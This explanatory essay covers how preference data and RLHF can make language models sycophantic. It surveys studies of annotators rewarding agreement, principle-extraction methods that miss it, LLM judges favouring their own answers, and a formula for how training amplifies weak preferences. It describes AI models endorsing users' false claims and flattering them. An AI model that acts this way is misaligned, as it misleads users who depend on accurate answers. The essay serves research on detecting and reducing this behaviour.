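Annotators tend to choose the response that agrees more with the user, but the preference is weak on average, and much of it comes from pairs in which the user is right. Extraction methods rarely return a principle about this preference. Agreement is harder to extract than confidence because a reader can't see it in the responses alone.

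### Why agreement is harder to extract

An extraction method can detect confidence from a response's wording alone, but to detect sycophancy it has to identify what the user believes, whether the response agrees with that belief, and whether it is true.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list seven ways a model can go along with a user's belief, including explicit agreement, leaving out a relevant concern, and abandoning a correct position because the user pushed back. Another is certainty matching, in which a model expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants because the user sounds sure. Certainty matching can make a response both sycophantic and overconfident.

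Hedging can be sycophantic too. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the response calls the science complex and still debated. Experts rated the response clearly sycophantic because it never states that the scientific consensus firmly rejects the link. Under a principle about confidence, the same response would count as suitably cautious.

### What WIMHF and ICAI return

WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt, so its features can't depend directly on what the user believes. The features closest to agreement with the user concern criticism. Movva and colleagues found that optimistic framing and omitting critique raised a response's win rate by 12 points on Community Alignment. Annotators for that dataset also disliked responses that take a critical stance and emphasise harms, while Reddit users liked them.

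Movva and colleagues call the critical stance "anti-sycophantic", but whether it is depends on what the response criticises. If a user complains about a landlord, criticising the landlord is a way of agreeing with the user.

Adding the prompt did not improve WIMHF's predictions, but this is weak evidence that the prompt doesn't matter for sycophancy. The test averaged over all pairs, and users state a view in only some of them, so the average could hide a large improvement on those pairs. WIMHF also subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, which probably cancels much of the shared prompt's effect.

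The input format that Findeis and colleagues describe for ICAI has columns for the two texts and the preferred text, but none for the prompt. The LLM that proposes principles therefore gets the user's message only if the developer has included it in the texts. Even then, the LLM has to guess from a single pair whether agreement with the user decided the choice, when length or tone would explain it just as well.

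In ICAI's bias study, Findeis and colleagues highlighted five principles, about length, numbered lists, definitive stances, vagueness and neutrality. None concerns agreement with the user. The LLM may never have proposed such a principle, the random draw from each cluster may have dropped it, or the researchers may have left it out when they chose from the 400 candidates. The relevance floor can't have removed it, because the study skipped that step.

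In a later comparison with a similar result, Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI and VibeCheck on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, once with expert labels and once with non-expert labels. Eight principles passed ICAI's filter across the two runs, most of them about detail. VibeCheck returned 19 axes, such as completeness, creativity and tone. No principle or axis was about agreement, but one would be hard to find in MultiPref. Its responses differ in how much they agree with the user in only 4% of pairs, or about 40 in a sample of 1,000, and annotators had almost no preference in those.

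### Agreement and flattery in Feedback Forensics

A preset list of traits removes the need to discover them in the data. Five of the 40 preset traits in Feedback Forensics concern agreement or flattery. The table shows four of them, with the change in win rate in percentage points (κ × 100) and the relevance in brackets. The fifth, "reinforces user's anger more", was relevant to at most 1% of pairs in any dataset.

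| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees more with the user | +31 (11%) | +12 (11%) | +4 (4%) |
| agrees with user even if factually incorrect | +29 (5%) | −8 (5%) | −36 (2%) |
| reinforces user's beliefs more | +36 (5%) | +13 (8%) | 0 (2%) |
| compliments the user's question or prompt | +13 (17%) | +15 (7%) | +47 (14%) |

Of the principles in these studies, the one in the second row comes closest to describing sycophancy, and its results differ between datasets. On Arena, the response that agreed with an incorrect user won about 65% of the time, more than six standard errors from chance over roughly 500 pairs. On MultiPref, such a response lost 68% of the time, about five standard errors from chance over roughly 200 pairs. The PRISM result could be due to chance. Because so few pairs are relevant, the principle's strength is only 0.02 on Arena, −0.01 on MultiPref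 and 0.00 on PRISM.

MultiPref also shows that annotators can like flattery without liking sycophantic agreement. Its annotators rewarded compliments more than the other two datasets' annotators did, but they penalised agreement with false claims. The compliments may matter mainly as a sign of warmth, since a friendlier tone (+42), politeness (+41) and enthusiasm (+46) had similar effects in this dataset.

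These numbers are better treated as leads than as findings, for several reasons. The words "even if factually incorrect" don't require the user to be wrong, so the annotator model could apply the trait to a response that agrees with a correct user. To apply it as intended, the model has to recognise false claims, and Gemini-2.5-Flash was poor at telling which of two responses was more correct. Findeis and colleagues checked the model's annotations against human ones for ten traits, none of which concerned agreement or flattery. The scores also don't control for length.

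### Earlier measurements

Before ICAI existed, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured agreement in preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They labelled the responses in HH-RLHF with features named in advance, including whether a response matches the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian regression, which estimates how strongly each feature predicts the annotators' choices while holding the others constant, and gives a range of plausible values for each effect. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs.

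The single coefficient for matching the user's beliefs averages over both users who were right and users who were wrong, so it is evidence of a preference for agreement but only suggests a preference for sycophancy.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. It also compares preferred and dispreferred responses in four preference datasets. The preferred responses were socially sycophantic significantly more often, but the differences were small.

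The average preference for agreement across a dataset can be small even if people strongly prefer it in particular situations. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. Few preference pairs involve such advice, so this preference would barely affect the average.

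### Grading agreement by whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' LLM grader judges the user's claim as well as the response. It labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable (for example, "my boss yelled at me today"). It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong response could do.

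The seven response classes also serve as an agreeability score, from 0 (strong challenge) through 3 (neutral reply) to 6 (explicit validation). The score measures agreement whether or not the user is right. A separate flag marks inappropriate agreement, which is agreement with a claim that warranted correction.

In the test against three humans, the grader flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, plus 24 that the majority considered acceptable, so it overestimates how common sycophancy is. The three humans were also authors on the paper, and they discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. On 99 further examples labelled by a panel of five experts, the grader was right 93% of the time.

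LLM graders agreed less on real preference data. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did the main grading, and two other models regraded many of the same pairs. Any two of the three models agreed on which response was more validating, or that both were equally so, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. They flagged 31% to 42% of responses for inappropriate agreement, depending on the grader. Comparisons between chosen and rejected responses are more reliable than these absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict is usually too strict with both.

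The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded examples. Community Alignment annotators choose among four responses, so each of that dataset's 10,964 examples became about three pairs. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

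| Dataset | Gap | Chosen response more agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The gap equals 100 times the strength of the principle "select the more agreeable response", measured on pairs in which the user makes a claim. The principle's accuracy, which leaves out ties, is 59% on both HH-RLHF and Arena. Annotators in the two datasets therefore favour agreement about equally, and HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because it has fewer ties. On Community Alignment the accuracy is about 52%, so the many ties only partly explain its small gap. The gap was also small (+0.7) among the English examples alone, so language doesn't explain it. All three graders found a positive gap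 in every dataset.

### Where annotators reward agreement

If annotators cared only about accuracy, the gap would be positive for valid claims and negative for invalid ones. The next table shows the gap for different kinds of claims. When a user made several claims, the label refers to the least valid one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
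| valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| unsupported, about the user's own character | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7 |
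| invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF comes fairly close to what a developer would want, with a large gap for valid claims and a small one for invalid moral claims. Arena's gap is largest where agreement is least appropriate. This fits Cheng, Lee and colleagues' finding about relationship advice, because an Arena voter is usually the person who asked for the advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that the annotator's role matters. Arena voters pick what they like, while Community Alignment's instructions may encourage people to think more explicitly about values.

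The +23.4 gap needs confirmation, though. The table includes slices with as few as 101 pairs, and if half the pairs in a slice that size were ties, the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points. A gap of 23.4 would still be more than three standard errors from zero, but it is also the largest in a table drawn from up to 105 combinations of validity, topic and dataset. By the same calculation, the +3.4 for HH-RLHF and the −2.3 for Community Alignment could easily be chance. The overall comparison was repeated with the other two graders, but the comparison by type of claim was not.

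The table also leaves out false factual claims, which are the easiest to check. For these, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a gap of +10.1 across 375 pairs from Community Alignment's American annotators, so this dataset doesn't consistently reward correction either.

The gap also varied with the user's attitude. When the claim was valid and the user seemed closed to disagreement, the gap was +21.8 on Arena and +19.3 on HH-RLHF, compared with +13.4 and +13.9 when the user seemed open to it. When an Arena user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so voters slightly favoured being corrected. When the stakes were high, meaning a wrong answer could do more harm, the gap in favour of agreement was larger on Arena (16.3, compared with 7.8 at low stakes) but smaller on HH-RLHF (2.9, compared with 12.5).

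### Inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback

The flag for inappropriate agreement tests sycophancy more directly than the agreeability score does. The grader also flags the opposite mistake, in which a response challenges a claim that didn't deserve it. The table shows how often a response that made a given mistake won against one that didn't.

| Dataset | Inappropriate agreement: share of pairs | Win rate | Inappropriate pushback: share of pairs | Win rate |
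|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 15% | 58% | 14% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20% | 55% | 9% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 13% | 50% | 3% | 39% |

Annotators on HH-RLHF and Arena reward inappropriate agreement, but only slightly. Arena voters react much more strongly against unwarranted correction, which loses about three times out of four. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable objection to being corrected when one is right.

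This result seems milder than the one from Feedback Forensics, in which Arena voters chose agreement with an incorrect user 65% of the time. However, the flag can also mark responses that silently build on the claim without endorsing it, such as a CV that exaggerates the user's qualifications. Voters may not notice such cases, or may care less about them than about open agreement. The grader also tends to flag acceptable responses, which would pull the win rate towards 50% if those mistakes are unrelated to the voters' choices.

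Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data "weaken the simple causal story" in which annotators' general preference for agreement teaches models to flatter. That seems right for the average pair, but particular kinds of pairs could still do harm, and this part of the study examined labels without training a model on them.

### What a useful principle has to say

A principle that mentions only agreement can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the cooking website collects 1,000 new pairs in which the user proposes an explanation, and one response agrees with it while the other disagrees:

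| | Annotators chose the agreeing response | Annotators chose the disagreeing response |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 720 | 80 |
| User is wrong | 40 | 160 |

The principle "select the response that agrees with the user" picks the chosen response in 760 of the 1,000 pairs, which gives it an accuracy of 76% and a strength of 0.52. It scores this high only because most of these users were right. When the user was wrong, the annotators chose the disagreeing response 80% of the time. The principle would probably still rank near the top of an extracted constitution, and a developer might wrongly take it as a sign of sycophancy.

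A developer who flipped or deleted all the labels that favour agreement would damage 720 good labels to remove 40 bad ones. The label on the sourdough pair, where the annotator accepted the mistaken theory about tap water, is one of the 40 bad ones.

She needs the principle "select the response that agrees with the user although the user's claim is false". It applies to the 200 pairs in the bottom row and picks the chosen response in 40 of them, which gives it an accuracy of 20% and a strength of −0.12. This correctly shows that the annotators penalise sycophancy. "Although" is better than "even if" here because it makes the principle irrelevant when the user is right.

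She should also test for the opposite mistake with the principle "select the response that disagrees with the user although the user's claim is true", which has an accuracy of 10% (80 of 800 pairs). Without this test, she might conclude that a dataset rewards correction when its annotators simply prefer responses that contradict users.

Neither principle works unless the annotator model has the user's message and a judgment of whether the claim is true. It is safest to make that judgment before anyone looks at the responses, so that a persuasive response can't influence it. Many claims about morals, relationships or the user's own talents are neither true nor false, so the principle needs broader wording for them, such as "although the claim needs correction or qualification". A principle about flattery should say "praises the user's work more than it deserves", because "praises the user's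 work" also describes a fair review of good work.

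## Whether the principles describe the data faithfully

Careful wording makes a principle clearer, but the constitution may still misdescribe the data. To be faithful, it would have to determine which response each principle favours and which response wins overall. Clifford and colleagues found that constitutions often leave both undetermined. The principles would also have to be the annotators' actual reasons, which are even harder to establish because the labels don't record them.

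Clifford and colleagues divide label reconstruction into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator model votes on each pair, and an executor produces one label per pair. The executor either combines the votes or, if it is an LLM judge, reads the constitution and the two responses directly. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, using constitutions of 30 principles each, and averaged the results over the 18 model-dataset combinations.

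### How different models apply the same principle

Suppose the cooking website's constitution includes "select the response that takes the user seriously". For the sourdough pair, one annotator model might vote for Response A, which accepts the user's theory about the tap water, and another for Response B, which examines it. Both readings of the principle are reasonable, but they would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about sycophancy.

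To measure how often this happens, Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles and ten ICAI+ principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models vote on them:

| Who votes | Agree on whether the principle is relevant | Agree on which response it favours, if both find it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, ICAI principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
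| The same model, repeated runs | 87.0% | 80.5% |

(The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for ICAI's principles, but its tables assign that figure to ICAI+.)

Random choices would agree on the favoured response half the time, so 72% agreement is modest. Clifford and colleagues conclude that models interpret the same text differently. They do, but most of the disagreement also occurs within a single model, which is inconsistent on about one vote in five even with its randomness setting at zero. Using a different model adds about eight percentage points of disagreement.

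The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement. On ICAI's principles, pairs that include it agree on 66% of votes, while other pairs agree on 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agree on 80%, about as often as the average model agrees with itself. Today's stronger models may therefore agree more often. A developer can measure agreement on each principle by having two models vote, and should rewrite any principle on which they often disagree.

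People also apply the same criteria differently. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used MultiPref annotators' scores on separate criteria to predict their overall choices. Their rule picked a response only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted an annotator's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when it used her own scores and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of other annotators. Some annotators may have adjusted their scores to fit their overall choice, which would make the 0.6% figure too low. Even so, a principle such as "select the more helpful response" evidently means different things to the people whose labels it summarises.

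### How votes become a label

Even if every model agreed on every vote, the constitution wouldn't include a rule for combining them. Suppose the cooking website's constitution has five principles, and the annotator model votes on the sourdough pair as follows. The accuracies are invented and represent accuracy on other pairs.

| Select the response that… | Principle accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
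| corrects a mistake in the user's message | 82% | B |
| gives exact quantities | 66% | not relevant |
| sounds more certain | 64% | A |
| gives one clear instruction | 61% | A |
| is more concise | 58% | A |

A majority vote picks Response A, three to one. A priority vote, which uses only the most accurate relevant principle, picks Response B. The annotator chose A, so the majority vote matches this label, but one match doesn't show that it's the better rule for the whole dataset.

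The choice of executor also affects what the constitution implies about sycophancy. The priority vote implies that these annotators reward correction whenever a user is wrong, while the majority vote implies that three minor style preferences can outweigh it. A developer who reads only the constitution's five sentences can't tell which interpretation describes the annotators.

Clifford and colleagues compared five executors on new pairs, using the same principles for each. Two of the executors, a decision tree and LightGBM, learn from the training votes how to combine the principles. The decision tree applies a series of tests to the votes, and LightGBM adds up the results of many small trees.

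| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with the LLM judge, ICAI | Agreement with the LLM judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The margins of error are 2 to 3 points for accuracy and 4 to 6 for agreement. With ICAI's principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote give different labels to more than a quarter of the pairs. Both use the same written principles, so the difference must come from how each applies and combines them.

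A single decision tree does worst, partly because it needs so many endpoints to reproduce a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that for an odd number d of principles, it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2). For 29 principles that is 16,384, far more than anyone could read. Smaller trees have to rely on a few principles, much as a priority vote does. The majority vote's better results suggest that many weak considerations influenced these annotators, which a short ranked list of rules would misrepresent.

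### What ICAI+ improves

ICAI+ changes only how the discoverer finds principles, by dropping weak candidates and rewriting middling ones. An annotator model tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs. In nearly all runs, a candidate counts as weak if it is relevant to less than 2% to 4% of the pairs or is less than 55% accurate, and as middling if its accuracy is between 55% and 65%. Rewriting adds conditions or exceptions, and the annotator then tests the new version the same way. This continues until 50 principles have passed, and the constitution's 30 principles come from those 50.

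ICAI produced many narrow principles, such as one about including more specific hashtags. Averaged over Clifford and colleagues' 18 combinations, its selected principles were right on 71% of the relevant training pairs but 60% of the relevant new ones, so they partly described quirks of the training sample. The accuracy of the ICAI+ principles fell less, from 66% to 62%. They were also relevant to more of the new pairs, 50% on average compared with 17% for ICAI's.

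This improved the majority vote the most, because the vote now counts about 15 principles on the average pair instead of five. Its accuracy rose by 4 points, to within a point of the LLM judge's. A developer can therefore use a majority vote while losing little accuracy, and can trace every label back to the principles that produced it.

The LLM judge gained only 1 point, although the individual principles had improved much more. One reason is that a principle can score well while repeating what other principles already cover.

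Some of the new exceptions may not work as written. One ICAI+ principle favours concrete details except when the prompt asks for brevity. The published template for the LLM judge includes the user's prompt, but the annotator model's contains only the two responses and the principles. Unless the response texts include the prompt, the annotator model has to guess whether the exception applies.

### Accuracy that comes from the judge

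As the AlpacaEval experiments showed, an LLM judge can score well by following its own taste, and the constitution then gets the credit.

Suppose a constitution settles 40% of the pairs and agrees with the annotators on 75% of those. A judge that guesses at random on the rest gets half of them right, for 60% accuracy overall. A judge whose learned preferences match the annotators' choices on 65% of the rest reaches 69%. The constitution explains none of the extra 9 points, which come from the judge's training.

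Clifford and colleagues' results fit this account. With ICAI's principles, the judge and the majority vote disagree on 26.6% of pairs, and the judge's accuracy is 3.8 points higher, so it must be right in about 57% of the disagreements. With ICAI+ principles, which leave less for the judge to fill in, it is right in about 52%. The largest gap in accuracy was on PRISM, where GPT-5.4-nano scored 69% as a judge and a majority vote over its own principles scored 59%. Part of the judge's advantage could also come from combining the principles more sensibly. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs the judge's score without a constitution or with an irrelevant one, which Henneking and Beger measured. Clifford and colleagues' results tables include neither score.

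Written criteria sometimes change a judge's choices very little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked answers to medical questions, once with five explicit criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs. The criteria may only have described what the judges already valued, but they also failed to remove the judges' bias toward their own answers. Judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges did, by 1.22 places with the criteria and 1.26 places without them.

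Better reasoning solves only part of the problem. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight judges exact results on five criteria and told them to call a pair undetermined if the criteria conflicted. With reasoning switched off, the judges picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. When a judge picked the same response in both orders, that response had always won more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting. In a similar test with reasoning switched on, judges broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

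A constitution normally gives a careful judge no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the responses directly and judge them under criteria that didn't say how to trade one off against another. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, the model picked a winner without stating its assumption.

This matters for an audit because a judge model biased toward agreement could reproduce sycophantic labels under a constitution that never mentions agreement. The high reconstruction accuracy would make the list of principles look complete, so the developer would have less reason to look for missing ones. A majority vote is safer, but it doesn't entirely remove the influence of the models' own preferences. Clifford and colleagues told the annotator model to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the response that "fits better overall", so its votes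 on vague principles may also reflect its general preferences.

### Several constitutions can fit the same choices

Suppose the cooking website's annotators choose the shorter response 80% of the time and pay no attention to certainty. In 90 of 100 pairs, the shorter response is also the more certain one. The principle "Select the more certain response" then matches their choice in 80% of those 90 pairs and 20% of the other ten, for an accuracy of 74%. The principle describes the labels well, although the annotators didn't use it.

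In a sample of 65 pairs, only six or seven would distinguish a preference for certainty from a preference for brevity. If the discoverer proposes only the rule about certainty, the developer will read that annotators like certainty. A regression that includes both features, such as WIMHF's length control, can separate their effects if the dataset is large enough, but it can't account for features that nobody thought to include.

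Findeis and colleagues connect this problem with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a model is the true explanation.

Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM once with DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o-mini, and used each model as the judge for its own constitution. The two constitutions scored 65.7% and 66.0% on new pairs. But DeepSeek's first ten principles include expressing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. A developer would form a different picture of the annotators from each list.

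The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges with similar preferences could score about the same whatever their constitutions contained. Under a majority vote, the two constitutions scored 65.2% and 60.8%. That gap could be chance with 400 test pairs, but one constitution may be better than the other.

Different selection algorithms can also produce different lists of principles that score about the same. ICAI ranks candidate principles by correct minus incorrect votes, and from the ICAI+ candidates it chose many near-duplicates about specific details and examples. Clifford and colleagues' method repeatedly adds the principle that most improves the majority vote on the training pairs, and it chose a more varied list from the same candidates. The LLM judge's accuracy was 66.4% with ICAI's list and 66.0% with the more varied one.

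### Why a principle matters even if nobody followed it

Findeis and colleagues say that a principle can fit the data without having caused any of the choices, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a constitution. They are especially concerned about constitutions for demographic groups, because someone could pick the least flattering of several equally good explanations and present it as what the group believes.

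They argue that a harmful principle is still worth knowing about. If it fits the labels, a reward model trained on them may learn it, whatever the annotators had in mind. In the cooking example, a model trained on the labels could learn to sound certain even though the annotators only wanted short answers.

This is a good reason to investigate such a principle, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cooking website's annotators wanted brevity, telling them to ignore tone would not help. The developer should collect pairs in which the shorter response is less certain, to separate the effects of length and certainty. Pairs edited to differ only in certainty would show whether it affects the annotators' choices at all.

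It is riskier to infer that the data are free of harmful biases because the constitution contains no harmful principles. Findeis and colleagues warn against this inference and consider ICAI very unlikely to find every harmful bias. Some biases are too rare to be included, and others are left out because a harmless principle explains the same labels. For example, the algorithm may return "gives one clear instruction" and omit "sounds more certain".

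### What annotators say about their choices

Some datasets include annotators' own explanations, which offer a partial check. Movva and colleagues used 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment that WIMHF had not been given. For each one, an LLM checked whether the annotator mentioned any of the roughly four features that WIMHF had marked as differing between the responses. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random features that WIMHF had not marked. If accidental matches are equally common in both cases, about 41% of the explanations matched for reasons other than chance.

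The result shows that WIMHF finds differences that people notice and mention. It doesn't show that those differences decided the choice, because people tend to mention a response's distinctive features whatever their reason for choosing it. The LLM also had instructions to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI". The test therefore can't confirm whether annotators liked or disliked a feature.

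Annotators' explanations can be wrong too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

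The page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so the swaps were harder to notice than in ordinary annotation work. Some people also gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Even so, the experiment shows that a fluent, detailed explanation doesn't prove that the person who gave it chose for that reason.

Annotators' stated reasons can still correct an LLM's guess about why they preferred a response. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences. A user writes that they have a "flurk" in their "glooben", and both responses ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer, more detailed response. Given only that label, an LLM could easily propose a rule about detail, but the annotator wrote that the other response seemed snarky and dismissive.

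*Beyond Preferences* used such reasons to build a constitution and compared it with one from ICAI. An LLM turned the stated reasons into candidate principles, grouped and summarised them, and scored them by how well they predicted the labels. Five of the ten final principles came from these candidates, and the other five came from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave in general. Of 51 people who read both constitutions, 41 personally preferred the new one and 10 preferred ICAI's.

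The survey measured which constitution people liked, not how accurately each one described the annotators, and an accurate description of biased choices should be unpleasant to read. The general value statements from PRISM may also explain much of the result. All 70 survey answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these themes were much more common in the PRISM statements than in the HelpSteer2 reasons. Fairness, for example, appeared in 11.5% of the statements and 0.7% of the reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new ones did no better than ICAI's.

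Approval of a principle may not mean much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a classic political science finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered.

In the same study, about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 records contained words related to factual accuracy, but none of ICAI's ten principles mentions accuracy. The principles concern clear structure, detail, politeness and answering the question. A developer who read only that list would conclude that accuracy hardly mattered to these annotators.

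ICAI may have missed a reason that influenced the annotators, or the annotators may have chosen detailed answers while believing they were choosing accurate ones. Hosking and colleagues' finding that an assertive tone hides errors makes the second explanation plausible. A developer could test it by checking the facts in the pairs where annotators cited accuracy. If the chosen responses are often wrong, the annotators need better ways to check facts. Instructions to value accuracy won't help, because the annotators already think they value it.

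## Whether a flagged principle predicts what training does

A principle that describes the labels well shows only that training might change the LLM's behavior. Users will notice a change only if a reward model learns the preference from the labels and reinforcement learning then turns the higher reward into different answers. (DPO does both in one step.) For the sourdough pair, the reward model would have to score replies that accept the tap-water theory above replies that question it, and the LLM would then have to accept such theories more often.

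A flagged principle is a false alarm if the trained model doesn't pick up the preference. If the model becomes sycophantic although the audit flagged nothing about agreement, the audit missed a bias. Researchers have found examples of both, but have usually tested one link at a time.

### How training can amplify a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference in the labels makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and call a preference pair "mixed" if one response endorses the user's belief and the other corrects it. Their condition is that B > 0, where

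B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

and P is the probability that an annotator chooses the endorsing response. If P is 50% in every mixed pair, B is 0. Only mixed pairs count, because a comparison between two endorsing responses says nothing about whether endorsing beats correcting. If the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, B equals the average reward of endorsing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones.

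Reinforcement learning then changes the share of responses that endorse the user's belief by

p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ (p₁ × m₁ + p₀ × m₀)

Here p₁ is the share of endorsing responses before training, and p₀ is the share of correcting ones. The average of e^(k × reward) is m₁ for endorsing responses and m₀ for correcting ones. The optimisation pressure k is 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the LLM close to its starting point.

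Suppose an LLM accepts the tap-water theory in 30% of its replies, and annotators choose the accepting reply in 60% of mixed pairs. B is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If correcting replies get a reward of 0 and accepting ones 0.41, then at k = 1, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 1.5. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.15 = 0.09, so the LLM now accepts the theory in 39% of its replies. The table shows what happens under more pressure and from other starting points:

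| Accepting replies before training | Annotators choose the accepting reply | After, k = 1 | After, k = 5 | After, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 30% | 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

Chatbot Arena voters chose a response with inappropriate agreement over one without it about 55% of the time. Even a preference this weak can change most of a model's answers if training optimizes for it strongly enough. But if the model almost never endorses mistakes, training has little to amplify.

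Shapira and colleagues also prove that accepting replies can win most mixed pairs and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten accepting replies each win 60% of their mixed pairs, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Accepting replies then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, yet B is about −0.09, because the fawning replies' very low reward outweighs the slightly higher reward of the rest. Very light pressure would make acceptance slightly rarer. At k = 1, however, acceptance would rise from 30% to 37%, because training drops the fawning replies and keeps the ones that annotators mildly like. So B gives the direction of change only under light pressure.

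The accuracy of the principle "select the response that agrees with the user although the user's claim is false" equals the average of P over mixed pairs. This accuracy is a reasonable guide to the direction of change but a poor guide to its size, which also depends on the pressure and on the starting model. The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and real annotators may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In one constructed counterexample that does not fit the formula, B is positive but the fitted reward model favours correction.

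Shapira and colleagues tested whether rewards predict behaviour, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from an LLM and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where endorsing responses had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

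This is good evidence that rewards predict behaviour on individual prompts. It also shows how an average can hide a bias. Correction received higher rewards on most prompts, so an audit that pooled all the prompts could find an overall preference for correction even though training made the model worse on a third of them.

### What reward models learn from their labels

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with the labels used to train them. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote responses to 100 questions to show more of that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair. Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

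The researchers then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs of the training data. The results for lists and jargon show why a principle's accuracy doesn't measure its danger:

- When only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The models learned this strongly and preferred structured rewrites 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed with them, and the two conflicted in only about 13% of cases. A developer who treated the list principle as a harmful bias would mostly have raised a false alarm.
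- When only one response had jargon, annotators chose it just 54.4% of the time. A principle with that accuracy would look negligible in an audit, yet the reward models conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices between the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can exaggerate small imbalances in their data. That is plausible, but all four models learned from the same data collection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the models' earlier training.

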